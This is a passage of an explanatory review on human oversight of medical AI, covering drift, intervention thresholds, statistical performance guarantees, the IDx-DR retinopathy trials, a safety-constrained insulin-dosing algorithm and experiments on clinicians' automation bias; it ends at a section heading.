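# Human oversight of learning systems in medicine: setting the thresholds for intervention

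## Learning systems in medicine and the people who oversee them

Medical AI is software that turns patient data into something a clinician or a machine can act on, such as a probability of bleeding on a brain scan, a warning that a patient's kidneys may fail, or a dose of insulin. In an American Medical Association study cited in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), two thirds of health care professionals reported working with AI, and many clinicians also wanted more oversight of it.

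*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Their work is judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a clinician who approves every output and catches none of the errors contributes nothing.

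### Locked and learning systems

A locked system gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. Tools that score head CT scans for haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) commonly work this way.

A learning system is software whose behaviour changes after release, which can happen in three ways. In continuous learning, the software adjusts its own parameters as new cases arrive, without a new release each time. For example, a sepsis alert warns of the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. A continuously learning version would use each patient's eventual outcome as a label (the true outcome or expert judgement used to score an output) and adjust its weights slightly every day.

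In versioned retraining, a developer gathers new data, refits the model and releases the result. Hospital models that predict acute kidney injury are updated this way. The model stays locked between releases, so an overseer at least knows what day it changed.

Finally, a system can adapt to one patient. Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm in a loop for people with type 1 diabetes, and some commercial systems re-estimate the wearer's insulin needs from recent use. Because what the algorithm learns about one wearer applies only to that person, average performance across thousands of users may be a poor guide to how well the system works for any one of them.

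Versioned updating and single-patient adaptation are both in clinical use in 2026. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that 44.9% had received software-version updates. That figure overstates how many devices learned, because an update can fix a bug or change the interface without changing the model. Continuous learning across patients remains mostly a research design. Regulators have generally authorised a specific version that has been tested, and this approach is poorly suited to software that keeps changing itself.

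Learning is separate from autonomy, which concerns who acts first, though the two are easily confused. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes silent deployment, where the tool logs outputs that no decision-maker sees, from "human-in-the-loop" use, where staff review an output before any action is taken, and "human-on-the-loop" use, where the tool acts and staff check afterwards. Both locked and learning systems can be used in any of these ways. A kidney-injury model may change with every version and still only give advice. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study in European device law, describes a semi-autonomous prostate-MRI system that rules out disease on some scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. It could do this with a model that has not changed since release. An insulin system can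 both adapt and act, often while its wearer is asleep.

Autonomy gives an overseer less time to catch an error before it has consequences. Learning also complicates oversight, because test results go out of date sooner when the system keeps changing.

### Drift

A locked system can still become less safe through drift, which is change over time in patients, data or practice that alters a system's performance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the usual causes: a different patient population, new clinical habits, new devices, revised coding systems, shifts in how common a disease is, and changes in the data that other systems supply. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that when the US Veterans Health Administration ran a risk model nationally, its false positives rose over time and its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were correct, declined.

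A tool's flags can become less reliable even when the tool itself has not changed. In an invented example, a head-CT tool flags 90% of scans that contain a haemorrhage and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. At first, 100 of every 1,000 scans contain one. The tool flags 90 of these and 45 of the other 900, so 90 of its 135 flags, or 67%, are right. Then the emergency department starts to scan many more people with minor head injuries, and only 40 scans in 1,000 contain a haemorrhage. The tool now flags 36 scans with a haemorrhage and 48 without one, so only 43% of its flags are right. Radiologists may start to ignore the flags because most are now wrong.

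A system can sometimes correct for drift by continuing to learn. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a long-running study of a kidney-injury model in which drift was uneven and updating improved performance. But learning can also go wrong, because the outcomes a system learns from already contain the effects of its advice.

In the sepsis example, again with invented numbers, 30 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs deteriorate without early treatment. When the alert fires, doctors treat early and only 10 deteriorate. A model that learns from these records without accounting for the treatment lowers its risk estimate from 30% to 10%. If the alert fires only above 15%, it no longer fires for these patients, early treatment stops, and the deterioration rate returns to 30%. A locked model would not make this error by itself, but a developer who retrained it on the same records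 would build the error into the next version.

### Three layers of oversight

Someone has to monitor the system in either case, and what they can observe depends on their role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance) and use head CT as one of their examples.

Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs. The reporting radiologist sees the tool's probability score, a highlighted region on the image and perhaps a pre-worded report, and compares them with the scan itself, earlier scans and the patient's history. If the tool has marked a harmless calcification as blood, she overrides it and changes the report. If it has missed a small bleed in someone who recently had brain surgery, she adds the finding and calls the neurosurgeons. Gaube and colleagues list postoperative change among the conditions in which such tools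 underperform. These corrections protect the patient being scanned, but they protect later patients only if she also records the discrepancy.

Systemic oversight uses aggregate data to find problems that individual clinicians may not notice. In a hypothetical department, twelve radiologists together catch about five bleeds that the tool missed in an ordinary month, but one month they catch fourteen. Each radiologist has seen only one or two, which is unremarkable, but the total is unusual. If the true rate were still five a month and the misses were independent, chance would produce fourteen or more less than once in a thousand months. Gaube and colleagues assign this monitoring to senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, who review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or an update. They can recalibrate or retrain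 the tool, restrict it to certain patient groups, or suspend it. In this example, they might stop using it for postoperative patients while they investigate.

The count of fourteen has a hole in it, however. It contains only the misses that a radiologist noticed.

In compliance oversight, regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers check audit findings and adverse-event reports against the tool's approved use, the contract and the law, which in the European Union requires human oversight of high-risk AI. In the head-CT case, they would check whether the tool's approval covered postoperative scans. If the fault lies in the vendor's latest version, a regulator can mandate retraining or restrict the approval everywhere the tool is in use, which no single hospital can do.

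The layers are roles, and one person may fill several. In automated insulin delivery, the patient, a parent or a school nurse usually oversees the system in real time, and clinicians review the accumulated data each quarter.

The evidence for the framework is limited. It grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and its co-authors filled in the worked cases themselves. They do not report a trial of whether hospitals that organise oversight in this way catch more errors. A hospital can use the framework to find a layer that nobody occupies, but it will have to measure for itself how well the people in the other layers perform.

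### What an overseer needs

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that holding the role of overseer is not enough to make someone able to perform it. They name four conditions, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises: the overseer needs knowledge of the system, enough time to check its output, the authority to dispute its advice, and a practical means of intervening.

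In a hypothetical hospital, an update last week made the head-CT tool worse at finding bleeds after brain surgery. The tool also sorts the worklist, putting flagged scans at the top. At two in the morning, with one radiologist on duty, the scan of a postoperative patient with a fresh bleed gets a low score and drops to the bottom of the list.

- If she lacks knowledge, because nobody told her about the update, the low score looks like any other low score and she leaves the scan where it is.
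- She may know about the weakness but have no time. Forty scans are waiting, and to open the postoperative ones first she would have to delay patients whom the tool has flagged, many of them correctly.
- Suppose she does find the bleed, and then another, and wants the tool off for these patients. She may correct her own reports, but only a committee has the authority to change how the department uses the tool, and it meets on Thursday.
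- Or the rules do let her switch it off, and she has no practical means of doing so. The control needs an administrator's login, and the department has kept no unsorted worklist to which she could return.

In every version the hospital could say truthfully that a radiologist reviews every scan.

Research on clinical work gives some support to the worry about authority. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which uses newborn discharge as its test case, found that staff who recognised, documented or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain control over the decision. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI in nursing, similarly says that a required sign-off records that a checkpoint existed but does not by itself show that the person signing could have stopped anything.

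The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II observes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that a large amount of governance falls to the individual provider in the room. According to The Regulatory Review, he contends that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI. Better training helps with a locked tool, whose weaknesses a radiologist can learn once, but each update to a learning system may make part of that knowledge out of date, and she cannot tell which part from her own cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore divides the work among developers, who document limitations and validate updates, healthcare organisations, which evaluate the tool locally and monitor it, and clinicians, who interpret the output for each patient. This seems more realistic than relying on clinicians' training, provided that the hospital does its share.

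Gaube and colleagues also count willingness as part of an overseer's capacity to act. A doctor may know about the fault and have the authority and login needed to stop the service, but not want to be the person who stops it over a problem that might turn out to be temporary.

### Four kinds of threshold

Part of the remedy is to make some of these decisions beforehand. An intervention threshold is a preset value at which a named person or mechanism must review, restrict, change or stop the system. Staff then don't have to argue at the time about whether fourteen misses are too many. Four kinds of threshold serve different purposes, shown here with invented values for the head-CT tool.

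| Threshold | What it applies to | What follows | Head-CT illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | One patient's output | Escalation: the case passes from the system to a person | A radiologist reads any scan with a score above 0.2 at once |
| Gate | A test before people reduce their checking | A pass allows less checking, or later checking | In silent deployment the tool must miss no more than 1 bleed in 200 before low-scoring scans may wait until morning |
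| Alarm | The performance of the running system | A named person investigates, restricts or stops it | Radiologists catch ten missed bleeds in a month |
| Update | A proposed new version | The new version goes live, or the old one stays | The new version must find at least as many bleeds as the old one, including in postoperative patients |

A gate keeps oversight in place until a system is shown to perform well, while an alarm sounds only when there are signs that it performs badly. Even when both use the same measurement, missing evidence has opposite effects on them. If a hospital collects very few labels, a tool will not pass the gate, which is the cautious result, but a tool that is already running could perform badly without setting off the alarm.

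The thresholds also depend on one another. A new version may be more accurate but give higher scores to all scans. If the case threshold stays at 0.2, far more scans will go to a radiologist at once, and she will no longer have enough time to check them. Whoever approves an update therefore has to review the other three thresholds again.

The literature offers few threshold values that hospitals can copy. Sebin and Karaman Sebin pair escalation criteria with responses. For example, a breach of the local performance boundary leads to restricted use, investigation, and then revalidation, rollback or suspension. They give no universal numbers, because an acceptable error rate depends on the intended use, the baseline risk, the staffing and the alternatives, and nobody has yet validated their scheme prospectively. Each hospital has to set its own values, and must first state what level of performance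 it expects from the system.

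## Stating a quality guarantee that can be checked

The head-CT gate above lets the tool miss no more than 1 bleed in 200, but it doesn't specify whether that limit applies to the test sample or to future patients. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the tool had passed, and both be right. Suppose a department runs it on 200 scans that contain a bleed, and it misses one. The head of radiology applies the limit to the sample and calls that a pass. A statistician applies it to future patients and objects that a tool with a true miss rate of 2.35%, nearly five times the limit, would miss one bleed or none in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

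A quality guarantee settles this in advance. For the head-CT tool, one with invented values might read:

> Version 3 of the tool gives a score below 0.2 to fewer than 2% of the scans that contain a haemorrhage, with 95% confidence. Two neuroradiologists, reading together, decide which scans contain one. The claim covers adults our emergency department scans between January and June, and it holds separately for patients with recent brain surgery. We assume the scanners and referral rules will stay the same. The hospital's quality office draws the sample and counts the misses.

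Nobody can refute "the tool is safe", but anyone with access to the scans could refute this.

### What each part has to settle

The miss rate in this guarantee can change a lot depending on who decides what was really on the scan. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, and gives its result without a clinician's review. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version that works with a cheaper handheld camera. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that it flagged, was 97.3% when expert graders judged the same handheld photographs, but 79.6% when they judged wide-angle stereo photographs together with a scan of retinal thickness. In a Dutch study of IDx-DR, sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme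 and 68% under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

The bound is the worst value that the hospital will accept. It depends on what happens to the patient when an error is not caught, so the hospital cannot derive it from statistics. A missed bleed may kill someone, while a false flag takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, so the two errors need separate bounds.

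The confidence level describes the test used to check the tool. At 95% confidence, a tool whose true miss rate was exactly 2% would pass no more than 5 times in 100. A radiologist cannot read the 95% as the chance that a particular output is correct. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) makes the same point about laboratory models, that an interval around overall performance is not enough to describe the uncertainty of a single output.

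The population and the period limit where and when the result can be applied. The period is easy to forget because validation reports are dated but seldom say when they expire. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, simulated a risk model over twelve months while the outcome it predicted slowly changed in frequency. The model's ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones stayed at about 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but the average gap between its predicted risks and the true risks grew from 0.02 to 0.12. A guarantee about ranking would have held all year even as the predicted probabilities became steadily less accurate. This is a toy example with chosen numbers, so it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

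Assumptions are the conditions that the test relied on, such as the scanner model or the skill of the person taking the image. Writing them down lets the overseer watch for changes between formal checks, because a hospital notices a new scanner long before it has enough labelled cases to detect a change in the miss rate.

Who does the checking also matters, because a vendor who selects the test scans, or who can adjust the software after seeing early results, can meet almost any bound.

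### The arithmetic of rare harm

A record with no serious errors is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect. If a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. After 250 cases with no serious errors, the bound is about 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in 1 case in 100 would still have an 8% chance of making none in 250 cases.

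A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at roughly 3/n after n cases with no error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free cases. If there is one error, it takes about 4,740 cases, and if there are two, about 6,300.

Good systems can fail this test too. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted value, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted value, it would fail about one time in four. A hospital that wants a fair chance of passing a good system has to plan for a larger sample and allow a few errors in it. It also has to fix the sample size beforehand, because a team that keeps adding cases until the upper bound on the error rate falls below the limit needs a sequential test instead.

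Only scans that contain a bleed can reveal a missed bleed. If 40 scans in every 1,000 contain one, a hospital would need 75,000 reliably labelled scans to get 3,000 bleeds. Few departments could collect that many for one version of one tool, so for very rare harms a hospital will often have to accept a looser bound, pool its data with other hospitals, or keep a person checking.

### The IDx-DR trial

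IDx-DR came with an unusually explicit guarantee for its time. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Participants were aged 22 or over and had no known retinopathy or symptoms of it. The software had to detect more than mild retinopathy, as judged by the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center from better photographs than the software received. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography operated the cameras after four hours of training. They could retake poor photographs and, if that failed, dilate the patient's pupils.

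IDx, which developed the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the system beforehand, held the results and blocked the company's access until the data were final. The graders did not see the software's outputs.

The researchers set a target and a floor for each measure, and the statistical test only had to exclude values below the floor. For sensitivity, the target was 85% and the floor 75%. For specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software cleared, the target was 82.5% and the floor 77.5%. Each test allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true performance was at the floor, and the system had to pass both tests.

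Of 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues reported that the system had exceeded its 85% endpoint for sensitivity. The point estimate was above 85%, but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%. With the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed roughly 900 people with more than mild disease to show that.

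Their treatment of missing labels is worth copying. Forty people had no complete grading, so the researchers recalculated the results assuming the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the floor. The FDA authorised IDx-DR partly on these results, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine.

Later users changed some of the trial's conditions. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital without dilating pupils or letting staff retake pictures that the software had rejected. Only 63.4% of patients got a result from the software, compared with 96.1% of the people with a completed grading in the trial. Staff could not obtain pictures from 10.5% of patients, and the software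 rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. These patients were also sicker than those in the trial, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from not dilating their pupils. When the software gave a result, it found 94.4% of severe cases, as judged by an ophthalmologist's examination.

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of screening software at an eye hospital in Lausanne. Of 1,350 patients, the researchers excluded 209 whose images the software had rejected. The software called 795 of the rest free of disease, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. The researchers concluded that clinicians can fully trust a negative result.

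The rule of three supports part of that. With no errors among 795 negative results, the upper bound on the share that are wrong is about 0.4%. But the programme had mostly enrolled low-risk patients whose earlier examination had been clear. Only four of the 1,141 patients had moderate disease, and none had severe disease. The software flagged all four, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 47%. A clinic with many advanced cases therefore could not rely on the Lausanne result.

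Pooling studies narrows the interval but does not solve this problem. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis of real-world studies of such software in general, found a sensitivity of 95.3% across ten datasets with 45,785 patients. Each clinic has its own camera, staff and patients, so the software's sensitivity there may be well above or below that average.

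### How an average hides a failing subgroup

Averages within a single hospital can mislead in the same way. In an invented example, the head-CT tool reads 1,000 scans with a bleed, 100 of them from patients with recent brain surgery. It finds 864 of the 900 ordinary bleeds (96%) and 60 of the 100 postoperative ones. Overall it finds 92.4%, with a lower bound of about 91%, so it meets a guarantee of at least 90% while missing two in five bleeds in patients who have just had surgery.

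The German study has real figures of this kind. The software gave a result for 63.4% of patients, but among the 141 whose pupils the team measured, it did so for only 32% of those with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Hunfeld and colleagues also could not get a full set of pictures from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients, so the people with most to gain from screening were among the least likely to receive it. The team analysed one factor at a time, so age or cataract may explain part of the difference.

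The obvious remedy is to set a separate bound for each subgroup in which the system might plausibly fail. Showing 90% sensitivity for postoperative bleeds takes 29 cases without a miss, or 46 with one miss. The guarantee at the start of this section is stricter. It requires a miss rate below 2%, which takes 149 postoperative bleeds without a miss to show. A department that sees five a month would need two and a half years to collect that many, but the guarantee covers only six months. The honest course is to set a looser bound for these patients, or to leave them out of the guarantee and have a radiologist read their scans promptly.

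A finding of "no significant difference" between groups does not guarantee that the software performs well in each group. In the 2024 trial of the handheld version, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity by sex, race or ethnicity. This is reassuring, but a trial can miss a real difference when a group is small. For example, in the 2018 trial the software found 16 of the 19 people whose central retina was swollen on a thickness scan, and the interval around that result ran from 60% to 97%.

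### Other forms of guarantee

A bound on an error rate is the plainest form, and three others are useful when it does not fit the question.

| Form | Content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on an error rate | The rate is below a fixed value, with stated confidence | Representative, independent cases with correct labels |
| Non-inferiority margin | The system is worse than a baseline by no more than a set amount | A baseline worth matching, and a like-for-like comparison |
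| Conformal prediction | A list of possible answers includes the true one in, say, 95% of cases on average | New cases that resemble the calibration cases |
| High-confidence constraint | A learning procedure has at most, say, a 5% chance of returning a solution that breaks a set limit | A limit that captures the harm, and data from the setting where staff will use the result |

A non-inferiority test suits a hospital that already has a working method and wants to know whether a replacement would do harm. The hospital calculates an interval for the replacement's detection rate minus the old method's, and the replacement passes if the lower end is a loss smaller than the margin. Suppose the old method finds 87% of disease and the margin is 5 points. If the hospital tests each method on a different group of 200 people with the disease, the interval extends about 6.6 points either side of the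 observed difference, so an equally good replacement would usually fail. If both methods read images from the same 200 patients and disagree on 16, eight in each direction, the interval extends only about 3.9 points either side of zero and the replacement passes.

How good a result looks depends heavily on the baseline. The handheld version of the retinopathy system met its non-inferiority endpoints with a sensitivity of 81.5% per patient, lower than the 87.2% the original achieved in its own trial. But Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, and 81.5% compares well with those figures. Someone has to choose the comparison before the trial, and that choice depends partly on what care patients would otherwise get.

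Conformal prediction works on single outputs. Suppose a developer sets aside 199 head-CT scans that have known answers and were not used to train the model. For each scan, she subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident error scores close to 1. She ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 190th, because 190 is 95% of 200 (the 199 scans plus the new one). If that score is 0.70, the system lists, for every new scan, each answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with a 90% probability of a bleed gets only the answer "bleed", while a scan at 60% gets both answers, so the department knows that a person should look at it.

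If the new scans come from the same mix as the calibration scans, the list will contain the true answer at least 95% of the time, whatever model is used. But the 95% is an average over all scans. If 100 scans in 1,000 contain a bleed, the lists could be right for all 900 clear scans and for only 50 of the bleeds, and coverage would still be 95%. The developer can calibrate separately on scans with a bleed if she has enough of them. Drift changes the mix of scans and retraining changes the scores, so either one requires a new calibration.

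### An algorithm that can return "no solution found"

All of these guarantees test a system after someone has built it. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed putting the test inside the learning algorithm. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, so that a value above zero means too much of it. The user also picks δ, the largest acceptable chance of getting a solution that behaves that way. The designer must then build an algorithm that satisfies

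Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when it trains on them. The probability is over the data: if many hospitals each ran the algorithm on their own sample from the same population, at most a fraction δ of them would receive a solution that broke the limit.

In the basic version, the algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then runs that test on the second part, because a candidate will look better than it is on the data used to find it. If the test does not show with enough confidence that g is at or below zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

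Suppose the limit on some harmful output is 5% of cases, δ is 0.05, and the candidate produces that output in 3% of cases in the second part of the data. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and colleagues use, adds a safety margin to the observed rate that shrinks as the data grow. With 1,000 cases, the upper bound is 6.9% and the algorithm returns no solution. With 5,000 cases, it is 4.7% and the candidate passes.

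Their medical example is a calculator for the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. The dose has two parts:

dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

The correction factor (CF) and carbohydrate ratio (CR) are settings that differ from person to person. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 gives 6 units of insulin and a CR of 8.5 gives about 7.1. In the simulated patient, the lower CR often caused hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

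1. A physician set a range for each value (8.5 to 11 for CR, 10 to 15 for CF), and the simulated patient used a random pair from those ranges each day. Without this variation the data would hold no evidence about alternatives.
2. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges. For each one it reweighted the recorded days to estimate how much low blood sugar the patient would have had with settings from that range alone.
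3. It compared a pessimistic estimate for each candidate with an optimistic estimate for the physician's original range. A candidate passed only if it came out at least as well on low blood sugar even then. Because all 28 estimates came from the same data, each could use only a 28th of the 5% allowance for error. This replaced the split into two parts.
4. From the candidates that passed, the algorithm picked the one with the best predicted control of blood sugar overall. If none passed, it returned "no solution found" and the physician's range stayed in force.

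Across 200 simulated trials, the algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always found one after about five. It never returned settings that made low blood sugar more common. A comparison algorithm without the safety test always returned settings, and with little data these often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised that outcome. The safety test caused little delay, because the comparison algorithm became reliably safe only after about 75 days, roughly when the algorithm with the test began to return solutions often.

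The method is attractive for oversight because the patient stays on the existing treatment when evidence is missing. But the guarantee is narrow. It limits low blood sugar relative to the physician's starting range, so if that range was poor, an equally poor replacement would satisfy it. It also covers only the harms that the user thought to define. The insulin version assumes that averages of the daily results approximately follow a bell curve, so the researchers call it "quasi-Seldonian" rather than fully guaranteed. The patient was also simulated, and Thomas and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle and warn against using it in the clinic as it stands.

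### Why a guarantee stops at the next version

Every test result above, except the insulin one, applies to one fixed version of a system. Retraining changes how the system turns inputs into outputs, and the retrained version was never tested on the old cases. Li and Plebani therefore recommend reassessing the performance claim whenever a developer retrains a model, moves a threshold or changes how input data reach it.

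Suppose that after an update, the head-CT tool detects 882 of the 900 ordinary bleeds, up from 864, but only 45 of the 100 postoperative ones, down from 60. Overall sensitivity rises from 92.4% to 92.7%. Anyone who assumed that the old subgroup result still applied would believe that the new version finds 60% of postoperative bleeds, when it finds 45%.

A hospital can transfer part of a guarantee from one version of a system to another if it measures how often the two disagree. It can count disagreements without any labels. If the versions give different answers on 1% of scans, the overall error rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point. That limit may be enough for common errors, but it isn't for rare ones, because a rate of 0.1% could still rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

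The retinopathy system shows that developers may accept a lower figure deliberately. Its developers adapted the software to a camera that sees less of the retina, and the new version missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Expert graders who saw only the same pictures also missed all 14, and Abràmoff and colleagues argue that none of those eyes needed immediate treatment. They also calculate that the cheaper system will find more disease overall if clinics adopt it at least 1.07 times as widely as the original. That may well be a good tradeoff for the public, but a clinic that switches cameras still has to replace 87.2% with 81.5% in its guarantee and decide whether its other safeguards can make up for the difference.

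Continuous learning makes this much harder. A sepsis alert that adjusts its weights every night has a new version to test each day, and no ward sees the required 3,000 patients in that time. The hospital can either hold changes back until it has enough cases to test them together, or seek a guarantee for the learning procedure, as in the insulin example, and accept that each run carries its own 5% risk.

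## Measuring what overseers catch and what false reassurance costs

Every guarantee so far applies only to the software. The patient's care depends on both the software and the person who checks it, and together they can do worse than that person would alone. A hospital that relies on an overseer therefore has to measure her performance as it would any other component's. The main measure is her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she notices and corrects.

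A radiologist's catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same cases she would have caught unaided. Suppose she catches 60 of every 100 bleeds that the head-CT tool misses. If these bleeds are faint and she would have found only 60 without the tool, its normal results did no harm. If she would have found 95, the tool's false reassurance led her to miss 35 more.

### Where false reassurance comes from

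False reassurance is a drop in vigilance after a signal wrongly indicates that all is well. A normal result from the system can have this effect on the clinician reading the case. It is part of a wider tendency, called automation bias, to accept an automated output and stop looking for evidence against it. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* gives the example of a pump that controls blood sugar in intensive care. Because the pump has managed patients with sepsis well before, a clinician who trusts it may not notice when it fails to detect that a patient with sepsis needs tighter control. Trusting the pump is usually reasonable, and it would save no work if a nurse rechecked every dose.

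A monitor that stays silent can reassure the safety team in the same way, even if it has too few labels to sound.

The presence of a human reviewer reassures people who aren't involved in the review. A vendor, hospital board or regulator may accept a weaker tool because a radiologist reads every scan. The radiologist, in turn, may read less carefully because the tool has passed its tests. Most experiments have studied only the effect on clinicians.

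### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI for the first reading. For the other three, they received results they believed came from AI programs, but a member of the research team had made them up, calling four of the cancers normal and eight of the clear films abnormal. The researchers left out one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

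Without AI, the remaining five readers missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the supposed AI called those films normal, they missed the cancers 20.7% to 33.0% of the time, depending on how they received the results. For the eight films that the supposed AI wrongly flagged, they recommended a needless CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it.

Small changes in presentation seemed to matter. The radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers when the program drew a box around suspicious areas on the films it called abnormal, although the films with those four cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other films. But the readings with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The radiologists also recommended fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's results would not stay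 in the patient's file, perhaps because disagreeing with a recorded result felt legally risky. The figures for missed cancers are rough because they rest on only 20 readings per condition.

The catch rate can be much lower when the missed cases are hard. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that compared readers with and without detection software. On cancers the software had missed, readers were right 46% of the time without it and 21% with it.

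Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 19.8% of mammograms and very experienced radiologists for 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all groups were right about 80% of the time.

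Intensive care doctors did much better in a simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI tool. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts cases where they asked for a senior opinion. After they had decided, the nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds worked only 5% of the time.

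The 83% catch rate is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the result. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that the tool had never been tested prospectively. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations, so part of their high catch rate may reflect a general readiness to reject the tool's recommendations.

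Language models may be harder to check, because they produce fluent arguments along with their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

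These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, and the cases were equally hard, the doctors given flawed advice were right on only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Some of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group had, rather than the harm of false reassurance. The trial is still a preprint, but it gives little reason to think a short course solves the problem.

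Clinicians also act on wrong outputs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm or blood-thinning drugs.

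### Explanations as a safeguard

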